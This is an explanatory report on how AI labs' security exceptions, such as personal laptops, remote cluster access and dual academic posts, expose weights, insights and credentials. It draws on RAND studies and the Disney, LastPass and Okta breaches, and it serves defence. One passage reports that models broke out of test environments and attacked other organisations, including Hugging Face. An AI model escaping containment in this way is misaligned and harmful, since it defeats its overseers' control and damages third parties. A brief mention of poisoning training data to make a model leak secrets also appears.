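# Personal devices, remote cluster access and dual academic appointments as security exceptions for AI researchers

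## What a security exception is and what it exposes at an AI lab

A security exception is a departure from an organisation's standard security rules that the organisation has approved, or knowingly tolerates, for a person or group. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, require staff to work on a company laptop, log in from the office or through an approved connection, and keep company material off private accounts. Some researchers work outside these rules by reading code on their own laptops ("bring your own device", or BYOD), using the lab's cluster (the linked computers on which it trains its models) from home, or holding a dual appointment, which means that a university employs them as well as the lab.

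What a security team can do about an exception depends on how it came about. An approved exception has an owner, someone with authority who heard the reason, agreed to it and can withdraw the permission. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, includes conditions of this kind in its proposed controls. Staff who want macros (small programs inside office documents) switched on must justify the request and go through a security review. Staff with permission to copy text or capture the screen in a protected environment are monitored when they do so. At the strictest of the report's five protection levels, the operating rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

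A tolerated exception is undocumented. For example, a team might discuss results in a private messaging group because everyone already has the app. The team lead is in the group, and nobody objects. The practice counts as an exception because managers know about it, but no one has set a limit on it or an end date.

Unnoticed departures from policy are not exceptions under this definition, since nobody in charge has agreed to them. For example, a researcher's laptop might copy her notes every night to a private cloud folder that the security team doesn't know about. The notes are no safer than if someone had approved the copying. Approved or tolerated exceptions can also become unnoticed: permission for a conference trip may stay in place after the trip ends, or the manager who knew about a messaging group may leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list policies that were written but never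 put into practice among the ways an attacker can get in. A lab can list its approved exceptions and ask managers about the tolerated ones, but it has to search for the unnoticed departures.

### What a thief would want

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that the 2026 study extends, explains their value by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris,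 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, added that the lab cannot monitor a stolen model running on someone else's machines, and that the thief can retrain it to remove the limits on its behaviour.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how used to build models, such as an architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. They are very valuable. According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

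A thief who steals weights has one working model immediately. An insight has to be used in training, which takes computing power, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained that technique before publication could have made all of its own models more useful.

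Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and session tokens that give access to a lab's model weights and code. A session token is a small file that keeps a user logged in, and a thief who copies it may not need the password or the second proof of identity. Credentials matter for security exceptions because they end up on whatever device the researcher logs in from. Even if a lab keeps all its weights and code on its own servers, a token on a researcher's personal laptop could give a thief access to them.

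### Why weights can stay on servers and insights cannot

Weights are easier to guard mainly because they are large. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and moves enough data for a defender to notice. RAND's 2024 report adds that most people who use the weights don't need to read them. Researchers can query the model or run experiments on it through an interface that never gives them the file. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a few servers and monitor those closely. This prevents many attacks that go through laptops, but not those that use a laptop's credentials to reach the server.

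Labs have not always worked this way. Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May talk on protecting data centres and weights, that weights were "sometimes" still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and that she expected labs to scale this back. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group that works on the strictest of RAND's levels, so she was well placed to know, but she made the remark in passing. She named no lab, gave no count, and did not say whether the laptops belonged to the labs or to the researchers.

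Insights do not have a natural home of this kind. A training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers remember, all at once, and a thief needs only one of the three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the places where copies build up:

- code and notebooks on researchers' personal devices
- email attachments, chat logs and shared documents
- abandoned branches of a codebase
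- drafts of talks, papers and grant applications

Many people also need an insight to do their jobs, from the researchers who improve a model to the engineers who make it run faster.

An insight can be valuable even if it is very short. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 report pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart likewise said that algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights because they are sometimes only a couple of lines of code.

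Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights, 38 carried over from the work on weights and six new. Five of the six don't require breaking into a computer. An attacker can watch or listen from outside a building, plant a recording device inside it, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw an employee out in conversation, or learn from people who have left. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs to centralise insights as far as they can, but consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. So even if a lab moves all its weights onto guarded servers, many of its insights will still be on its researchers' laptops, in their chats and in their homes.

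### Attackers and security levels

How much an exception matters depends on who might exploit it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level for defending against each class. The 2026 report kept the classes and applied the same five levels to insights.

| Level | Attackers it answers to | People | Time | Budget |
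|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

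The figures are rough equivalents, and those for level 3 describe outside groups. An insider, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, has far less money and skill but already has access. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop all or most attacks by the corresponding class of attacker, while level 5 requires only that this claim be plausible.

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 report, and they largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They disagreed on levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab can be at different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

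Labs do not publish their levels. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with some much lower. This seems to conflict with her remark about laptops, because level 2 requires a lab to store weights only on servers. Either the laptops were at the lower-level labs, or some labs had met most of level 2 but made an exception for their researchers.

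The table's budget column is also a poor guide to the cost of an attack that exploits an exception. Under the definitions of the three lowest classes, an outside attacker starts with no access to the organisation, but someone who buys a researcher's stolen session token starts with access and appears in the lab's systems as an employee. RAND makes a related point about level 3, where the measures that restrain insiders also restrain outsiders who have got into an employee's device. The level 2 threat model does not include insiders, so a lab at that level has not planned for insiders or for outsiders using an employee's device.

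Even without outsiders, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees, all of whom can read the full weights. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one does is nearly two in three. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the employees act independently. The same calculation applies to 50 laptops that each have a small chance of being compromised. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

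### The assumption that each exception drops

To identify a security exception, it is more useful to ask which assumptions behind a lab's ordinary protections no longer hold than to rely on the lab's own wording. If the rules let everyone use a private phone, nobody who does so formally has an exception, yet the lab knows no more about those phones than if it had banned them and not enforced the ban.

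A lab that allows personal devices can't assume it controls every machine its researchers use. The lab decides when a company laptop's software updates and whether its disk is encrypted, and can lock or wipe the laptop remotely. Researchers make those decisions on their own laptops, which they may share with a partner or child.

With remote access, the lab may own the laptop, but it does not control the room, the network or who can see the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that AI research now takes place in homes, co-working spaces and conference venues, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building.

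A dual appointment gives the researcher a second employer, a university with its own accounts, machines and administrators, which expects its staff to publish and teach. There is little published evidence on the risks of this arrangement. The 2026 report warns of insights being revealed in paper submissions and grant applications, and of fictitious academics who propose collaborations. But these risks apply to any researcher with academic contacts, so they give little indication of how much risk a second post adds.

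One person can have several exceptions at once. A professor who logs in to the lab from her own laptop at home breaks all three assumptions, and a company laptop would restore only the first.

### Three hard cases

A researcher who signs in to a personal browser account on a company laptop can expose work passwords, even though the lab controls the machine. Browsers offer to save passwords and copy them to every device that uses the same account, so a work password can end up on a home computer the lab has never seen. This case belongs with personal devices, and it shows that the assumption has to cover accounts as well as hardware. It will often be an unnoticed departure, because an inventory of laptops would not reveal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs separate research from general browsing, for example with a separate browser profile.

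A personal phone used only to approve logins is a borderline case. It holds no code or documents. The 2026 report recommends that labs enrol phones that "access insight systems" in central management, and a phone that only confirms a login arguably doesn't. I would still count it as a narrow personal-device exception because it holds half of a credential. An attacker who controls the phone can approve a login but also needs the password, which the same phone might help them get. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo cited a research paper showing that malware on a phone lying on a desk can work out a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer. In principle, one compromised phone could therefore supply both halves of the credential. However, Nevo was citing research rather than an actual theft, and any phone on the desk could do the listening, even one that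 doesn't approve logins.

A visiting professor who works on a lab laptop in the lab's office meets the assumptions about device and place. Whether she meets the remaining assumption depends on her university post. If she has resigned it, she is an ordinary employee with academic contacts. If she keeps it, even on unpaid leave, she holds a dual appointment. The laptop protects the weights and her credentials as well as it would for any colleague, but it has no effect on what she remembers when she returns to her department or what she writes in a grant application from her university account. The nearest control in the 2026 report is a level 4 requirement that staff with access to the most sensitive insights disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion.

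## Why labs let researchers work outside the standard rules

Labs grant exceptions mainly because they expect strict rules to slow research down. Their staff seldom spell out the whole argument, but researchers' remarks and press reports supply most of it:

1. AI research advances by fast trial and error.
2. Long training runs need attention at any hour.
3. Security restrictions slow this work.
4. A slower lab loses to its rivals.
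5. So a lab should expect to lose more from delay than from theft.

The four premises all concern the harm caused by delay. They don't address how likely a theft is or how much damage it would do, so someone could accept all four and still refuse every exception. Some of the premises also support only much narrower exceptions than a personal laptop or an open-ended right to work from anywhere.

### Trial and error

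A researcher who wants to improve a training method changes something, runs a test, reads the result and decides what to change next. Small delays between tests add up. A ten-minute approval before each of twelve tests takes two hours out of a day. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described a company that prized speed and, according to Dataconomy, compared it to Facebook in its early "move-fast-and-break-things" years. Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, a summary of the same account, adds that staff could start projects on their own initiative.

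French-Owen also reports that staff who started projects independently duplicated one another's work, and that the central code repository became "a bit of a dumping ground", which often caused failures or long waits. The company presumably lost some of the time that its loose rules had saved.

Trial and error is a poor reason for using a personal laptop. Large tests run on the cluster, so the laptop doesn't affect how long they take, and a company laptop can start them as quickly as a personal one. The need for speed is a reason to give researchers quick access to the cluster, perhaps from home as well.

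### Faults at night

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. If a fault stops the run at 11 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 8 a.m., the chips are idle for nine hours. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Spread evenly over a hypothetical 100 days, that is about $32,500 an hour, so nine idle hours would waste nearly $300,000. A lab therefore has good reason to want someone to fix the fault at night.

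This doesn't mean that every researcher needs access at every hour. A lab can put a few engineers on call with company laptops, or pay a night shift to work in the office. Software can also restart some failed runs from the last saved copy without human help. The argument depends on how often a fault needs someone who isn't already in the building. French-Owen's account of work past 11 p.m. is little help here, because it covers the seven weeks in which his team rushed to build and release Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

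### What the restrictions cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support the claim that restrictions slow research only for the higher security levels. They expect the measures at levels 1 and 2 to impose a minimal burden. At level 3 staff begin to notice the constraints, and at levels 4 and 5 the constraints are likely to change how the whole organisation works. Many level 2 measures, including central management of devices, impose little burden for the protection they give. The heavy burden of level 5 is therefore not a reason to object to a managed laptop.

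Security interferes with productivity more when a lab is protecting insights than when it is protecting weights, because guarding ideas means restricting conversations, documents and travel. A lab divides its secrets into compartments, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. The rule could prevent researchers from having some ideas at all, as well as making them wait for permission.

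The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed strongly about security measures that would do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. They agreed that strong restrictions slow research, and they generally accepted both that strong security was needed and that it had serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified those drawbacks in a particular organisation.

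Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the money, but most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The two groups may disagree about cost partly because they are planning for different attackers.

RAND gathered these judgements around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. Two weeks beforehand, they received worksheets for rating how feasible each attack was and how well the proposed defences would work. The researchers combined yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and sorted the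 notes and transcripts by theme. They asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on a draft.

This method is better suited to judging attacks than lost research. The scores compare attackers with defences, and the exercise did not measure how many hours or experiments researchers would lose under a rule. RAND lists only one participant with expertise in AI research, and most of the others specialised in some branch of security. The participants' agreement that strong measures are costly still carries some weight, because security specialists have little reason to exaggerate the cost, but it gives a lab no figure to compare with the risk of theft.

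### Rivalry and the warnings at OpenAI

Labs react quickly to one another. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", an instruction to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. Two weeks earlier, Google had released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best software, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

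In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation into how OpenAI had weighed this rivalry against security, available on AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the lab's technology with relative ease. Some concluded from these conversations that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

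Much of the concern was about how widely staff could read one another's work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. A repository this dense and complicated may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that three sources said researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews.

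Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the argument from rivalry most bluntly. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure even against America's greatest national adversaries. He was describing what leaders want and didn't show that their choice was correct.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. The company says the shared repository does not contain all its code or the model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets,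 raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) quoted the company's head of security, Matt Knight, as saying that it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both his claim and the employees' complaints could be true, because a company can spend on security and still give its staff too much access.

The investigation is good evidence that some employees saw a conflict between speed and security. It does not establish that the weaknesses they described led to a theft or enabled the recording device that OpenAI found in a conference room in 2026. It also does not deal directly with laptops or remote work. Broad access to code was standard at OpenAI, but it makes any exception more dangerous. If one login opens most of a company's code, a thief who steals it from a researcher's home computer gets far more than that researcher's project.

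OpenAI's later conduct suggests that a leading lab can tolerate some delay. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI has said that 25 percent of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). If these are the same effort, the reassignment may have been temporary. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint of more than 250 people that took precedence over everything except critical business operations and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

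Labs have slowed other work too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems. A delayed release is weaker evidence than the reassignment, since a lab can continue its research while holding back a finished model. A sprint is also easier to tolerate than a permanent rule. Still, these cases make it hard to argue that any loss of speed would be fatal.

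Rivalry is also a reason to prevent theft. If exceptions made a lab 2 percent faster, it would gain about a week a year. A rival that stole a method the lab had spent six months developing could save most of that time, provided it had the engineers and computing power to use the method. If every lab grants the same exceptions, they all become easier to steal from without gaining on each other.

Labs also compete for staff. According to EconoTimes, Reuters said that OpenAI and Anthropic's comparatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. This is a reason to let colleagues share ideas, and academics may also want to keep a university post. It is a much weaker reason to let people use their own laptops, unless good candidates turn down jobs over having to use a company one.

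### Who gains the speed and who bears the theft

A lab that compares delay with theft can do the sum correctly and still reach a decision that is bad for everyone else. Let *D* be the lab's expected loss from delay if it refuses an exception, *p* the extra probability of theft if it grants one, and *L* the lab's own loss from a theft. The lab does better by granting the exception when

*D* > *p* × *L*.

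If a theft also costs other people an amount *H*, a decision that counted their losses would require

*D* > *p* × (*L* + *H*).

In an invented example, a delay would cost the lab $2 million, and the exception that avoids it would add one percentage point to the probability of a theft costing the lab $100 million. The exception adds $1 million to the lab's expected loss, so the lab grants it. If the theft would also cost others $400 million, the total expected loss rises by $5 million, which is more than the delay would cost. The lab would still grant the exception, however large the cost to others, because it counts only its own losses.

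A lab can gain from rushing its work while other organisations suffer the harm. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard, reports that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same story under the same title, summarises OpenAI's response as a commitment to safety and to prompt action on reported problems. The tests were not a security exception for researchers, and no one stole anything from OpenAI.

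A lab may also overlook harm to national policy. The United States restricts exports of AI training chips to China, and GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* discusses lax security at AI companies in light of those restrictions. In the 2023 breach it covers, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, saw implications for national security. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

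The objection about shared harm has limits. Faster research also benefits other people if useful models reach them sooner, and a full calculation would count that benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the spread of general improvements in AI usually hurts the company that made them, but that experts dispute whether it is good or bad for society. *H* could be negative for a method that only makes models cheaper to run. The objection is strongest for insights that would help people build weapons or carry out attacks.

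Nobody has reliable values for *p* or *H*, and RAND did not try to quantify the theft of particular insights. This gap probably favours exceptions, because a researcher who can't log in complains the same day, while a lab may never learn that someone copied its code. The values also change, so an exception that made sense for a small lab in 2022 could be a mistake at the same lab now. OpenAI accepts in *Security on the path to AGI* that its responsibility to strengthen security grows as its models become more capable.

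### Urgent need and convenience

The strongest case for an exception is an urgent fault in a training run at night. The lab can estimate what waiting would cost, the engineer has a specific task, and the need ends when the run restarts. The same facts justify limiting her access. She needs to read the error logs and restart the job from home on a company laptop, but she doesn't need to copy the weights or read the code of unrelated projects. RAND's level 3 measures include just-in-time privileged access, which gives someone powerful permissions only while they need them, so hers could expire in the morning.

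A researcher whose company laptop breaks at 2 a.m. might ask to use her own. The lab could meet that need with a spare company laptop or a second engineer on call, without giving her standing permission to use a personal device. At security level 5, the lab would refuse even remote login and accept that chips would sit idle.

A busy period before a launch is a weaker reason for an exception, because the lab can plan for it. If managers know that a team will work late for seven weeks, they have time to issue laptops and arrange protected access. Some needs justify one exception but not another. A researcher with a sick child, for example, may have to work from home but can use a company computer.

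Many requests rest only on convenience. A researcher may want to carry one laptop instead of two, keep a familiar setup, or discuss results in an app that everyone already uses. Such preferences can reflect a real problem, such as a slow company laptop that wastes hours every week, but the lab can solve that by buying a faster one.

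## How a personal laptop, phone or account gives attackers a way in

When a lab lets researchers use their own equipment, the risk depends largely on how much of it the lab can see and control. A researcher may work on a personal laptop that the lab doesn't know about, or on one she has enrolled in the lab's management system. Her phone may be the only personal device she uses for work, for email and approving logins. Or she may work on a company laptop but sign in to a personal account on it.

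| Arrangement | What the lab can see | What the lab can control | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged personal laptop | Logins to its own services, and what the account opens there | The account, which it can block | Everything on the laptop, including private software and downloaded files |
| Personal device enrolled in company management | Also the system version and often the installed apps | Also some settings, and the deletion of company data | Private use, and malware that hides from the management software |
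| Personal phone for mail and login approval | Mail access and each approval | The mail account, and which phones may approve logins | Calls, texts and other apps |
| Personal account on a company machine | The machine and its software | Whether staff can sign in to personal accounts at all | What the account copies elsewhere, and which other devices use it |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that if staff open company systems in a browser on an unmanaged laptop, the employer can have no confidence in how secure the laptop is and no reliable way to stop data leaving it. An attacker who has taken over the laptop can read what the browser displays and collect the passwords and session tokens stored there. The NCSC's guidance was central to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator,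 fined a password-manager company £1.2 million.

Enrolling a personal device tells the lab more about it and lets the lab require a recent operating system, refuse access to devices that lack one, and delete company data remotely. But the owner may have used the device for years before enrolling it. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD*, a device with such a "previous life" may not report its own health accurately.

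If a phone both approves logins and receives password-reset emails, whoever controls it may be able to get both the password and the approval. An attacker may not need malware, because a phone call or text can persuade the owner to approve a login, and the lab would see only the approval. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the American telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that the success of such deception on mobile devices rose by 40 percent.

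A lab can also control one kind of device well and overlook another. LastPass, the company the ICO fined, made staff enrol any phone they used to read company mail in Outlook, and it could wipe company data from those phones. But in 2022 an attacker got in through an engineer's home computer.

### A download at home

The best public accounts of such intrusions come from outside the AI industry. A 2024 attack on Disney is the closest to an AI researcher's situation, because it began with an AI tool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* summarises the plea agreement of the hacker, Ryan Kramer. In early 2024 he posted a program on the code-sharing site GitHub and other platforms. He presented it as a tool for making AI art, but it contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded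 it. A Disney employee downloaded it on a personal computer, and at least two other people also fell victim.

Kramer aimed his malware at AI users. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* reports that he hid it in an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) reports that the employee was trying out new AI technology at home and that the tool did produce images. He therefore had little reason to suspect it. AI researchers are probably more exposed to this trick than most people because they often try unfamiliar tools within days of their release.

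A senior LastPass engineer in the United States ran a genuine but outdated version of Plex, a media streaming program, on a home desktop. His Plex account was unrelated to his job. The version he ran had a serious flaw that was already publicly known. On 12 August 2022 an attacker used the flaw to take control of the computer and install a keylogger, which records what someone types.

Neither employer managed the computer, so neither could have seen this stage. If the LastPass engineer's desktop had been enrolled in device management, a software inventory could have revealed the outdated Plex. The fake art program would have been harder to catch. The Disney employee's antivirus software found nothing, but a second product detected the malware almost immediately. A management system that relied on the first product would have listed the machine as healthy.

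### Passwords and session tokens

Kramer gained access to the session tokens on the employee's computer and to the employee's password manager, which held logins for both personal and work accounts. Many of the accounts required a second proof of identity, but the employee had set up the password manager to supply that too, so Kramer had both factors. The manager itself opened with just a user name and password.

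The LastPass engineer had linked his personal and business password vaults, as was common at the company, so one master password opened both. The attacker captured that password with the keylogger, then got past the second factor with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the computer as trusted. The ICO reasons that if the vaults had been separate, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer next opened the business vault directly.

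An employer can't see someone copy passwords and tokens from a computer it doesn't manage, so its first chance to notice the theft is when the thief uses them. A session that suddenly moves to an unfamiliar network is suspicious, but this also happens when a researcher leaves home for a café. If the thief works through the victim's own computer, the employer sees no change of network because the connection comes from the usual address.

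### Chat, documents and code

In May 2024 Kramer used the employee's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, to download about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Disney channels. That averages about 35 gigabytes a day over the month, far more than anyone would need for reading messages. Disney's Slack records could have shown that one account was collecting material from across the company.

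Disney appears to have learned of the theft from the employee. On 11 July a stranger sent him a message that mentioned a private workplace conversation, and he called the company's response team. The team confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account but saw nothing suspicious on his company laptop, and told him to check his personal devices. By then the hacker had had access to his home computer for five months, according to The Wall Street Journal, though the plea agreement dates the download to April or May, which would make it two or three months. Kramer published the files on 12 July. A court later sentenced him to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reports.

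An AI lab might not get such an obvious warning. Kramer took everything he could, but a thief who wanted one training method could search for it and open five documents, which would look like a researcher's normal work. The lab would be more likely to notice if the account opened material from a project its owner had never worked on, but that is also normal at a lab where everyone reads widely, as staff reportedly could at OpenAI.

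### Keys to other systems

Chat messages and documents often contain passwords or keys that someone shared to save time. Fortune (2024) reported that the stolen Disney data allegedly included code, login information and links to internal websites. The court papers do not describe Kramer using those logins to enter other Disney systems, but the LastPass attacker did use stolen logins to enter other company systems.

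LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Opening them required an access key and an encryption key. LastPass stored the encryption key in encrypted form, and only four senior engineers had the means to decrypt it, which they kept in their business vaults. An attacker had copied the encrypted key in an earlier intrusion through a company-issued laptop, but LastPass believed the key was safe because the means to decrypt it were stored elsewhere.

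The company replaced its access keys between 16 and 18 August. But an intruder was in the engineer's vault on 19, 20 and 22 August and could collect the new ones. Using both keys, the attacker copied the backup between 19 August and 22 September. The backup contained the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers, along with other personal data. It also contained the customers' saved passwords, which remained encrypted.

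LastPass received its first automatic alert about this intrusion on 15 October, when the attacker tried something the account did not normally do. By then the copying had been over for more than three weeks. The alert went to a mailing list mainly of people from a sister business, and the recipients were confused about who should investigate. The alert took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team. Amazon had records of the copying, but reading a backup with valid keys hadn't set off an alarm.

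LastPass let staff reach its internal network only from a company laptop, over a protected connection and with a second factor, but they could open the vaults in a browser on any computer. A lab can make the same mistake if it restricts its cluster to company laptops but lets researchers use their home computers to open the password manager that holds the cluster's keys.

In *LastPass breach update*, security researcher Palant (2023) objected that LastPass was blaming its employee. He asked what policy had let someone open such critical assets from a home computer, and whether the company had approved it. The ICO later found that LastPass had allowed the practice, so this was at least a tolerated exception. It concluded that banning personal devices would have greatly reduced the risk without removing it, and accepted that LastPass could have limited the ban to staff who held the most sensitive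 credentials. A lab could likewise start by banning personal devices for the few people who hold keys to its most valuable systems.

### A personal account on a company laptop

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, controlled the laptop involved in its 2023 breach. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the laptop's Chrome browser. The profile had saved the username and password of a service account (a shared account meant for software) that could view and update customer support cases. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thought the attacker had most likely broken into the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

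Between 28 September and 17 October the attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser sessions that contained session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five customers. DeBlock's *Okta Hack* lists a November report that the breach had affected all users of Okta's customer support.

Okta had logged the downloads, but for 14 days it searched its logs for the wrong type of event. It was looking for the event recorded when someone opens a file from within a support case, but the attacker had used a separate Files tab, which records a different one. Although two customers, 1Password and BeyondTrust, had reported suspicious activity by 2 October, Okta found the downloads only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious network address on 13 October.

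Okta's main fix was a simple change to a Chrome setting that stopped staff from signing in to the browser on company laptops with a personal Google profile. Okta also introduced a feature that makes its customers' administrators log in again when their network changes. This would hinder a thief who copied a token to another computer, but would do little against someone in Kramer's position, who had access to the victim's own machine.

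### How far the cases carry over

AI labs use browsers, chat services and cloud storage much like those at Disney, LastPass and Okta, so the same route should work against them. An intruder in a researcher's chat account might get a training recipe but not the model if the lab keeps its weights on guarded servers. If the lab shares server keys in chat, the intruder might get both.

It is harder to say how often this happens, because the figures cited here don't separate out personal devices or AI labs. Mandiant, Google's security business, found stolen credentials in nearly 40 percent of financially motivated intrusions in 2024, about twice the share in 2022, according to the Wall Street Journal. In Verizon's 2026 data, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches. The two categories can overlap. The LastPass attack began with a software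 flaw at the engineer's home, but the attacker used valid credentials on the company's own systems.

Some kinds of theft are also more likely to become public than others. The ICO could investigate LastPass because the attacker had taken personal data, and the Disney theft became public because the hacker published the files. A thief who wants to use a training method has no reason to publish it, and the lab may have no customers to notify, as in OpenAI's 2023 breach. The lack of published cases at AI labs is therefore weak evidence that their staff's personal devices are safe.

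### Code and notes on personal devices

If a researcher has saved code on her own laptop, an attacker who gets into the laptop can copy the code without entering any of the lab's systems. The lab can't revoke that copy the way it could cancel a stolen token.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people often make extra copies deliberately, as backups or for local work, then protect them poorly or forget to delete them. Such copies contributed to breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. None of these organizations is an AI lab, and the RAND researchers say that copies of AI code may exist on personal devices but don't estimate how common they are.

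The UK government's *BYOD Guidance Device Security Considerations* warns that automatic backups and cloud storage can copy work data to many places. For example, a researcher might download a notebook (a document that mixes code, results and comments) to her own laptop to read on a train. The laptop automatically copies it to a drive at home and to a personal cloud folder. If she deletes the file from the laptop, the copy on the drive remains, and the one in the cloud folder may too. The lab's records show only one download by an authorised person.

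Personal accounts with AI services also create copies of company data, even when employees use them on company machines. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 67 percent of users in Verizon's data reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices, and that employees uploaded source code and technical documents. At an AI lab, the service might belong to a competitor, and a researcher who asks its chatbot to fix a training script puts a copy of the script on the competitor's servers. Lab staff may do this less than other workers because they have their own company's models to use, but Verizon's figures cover many industries and don't show whether that is true.

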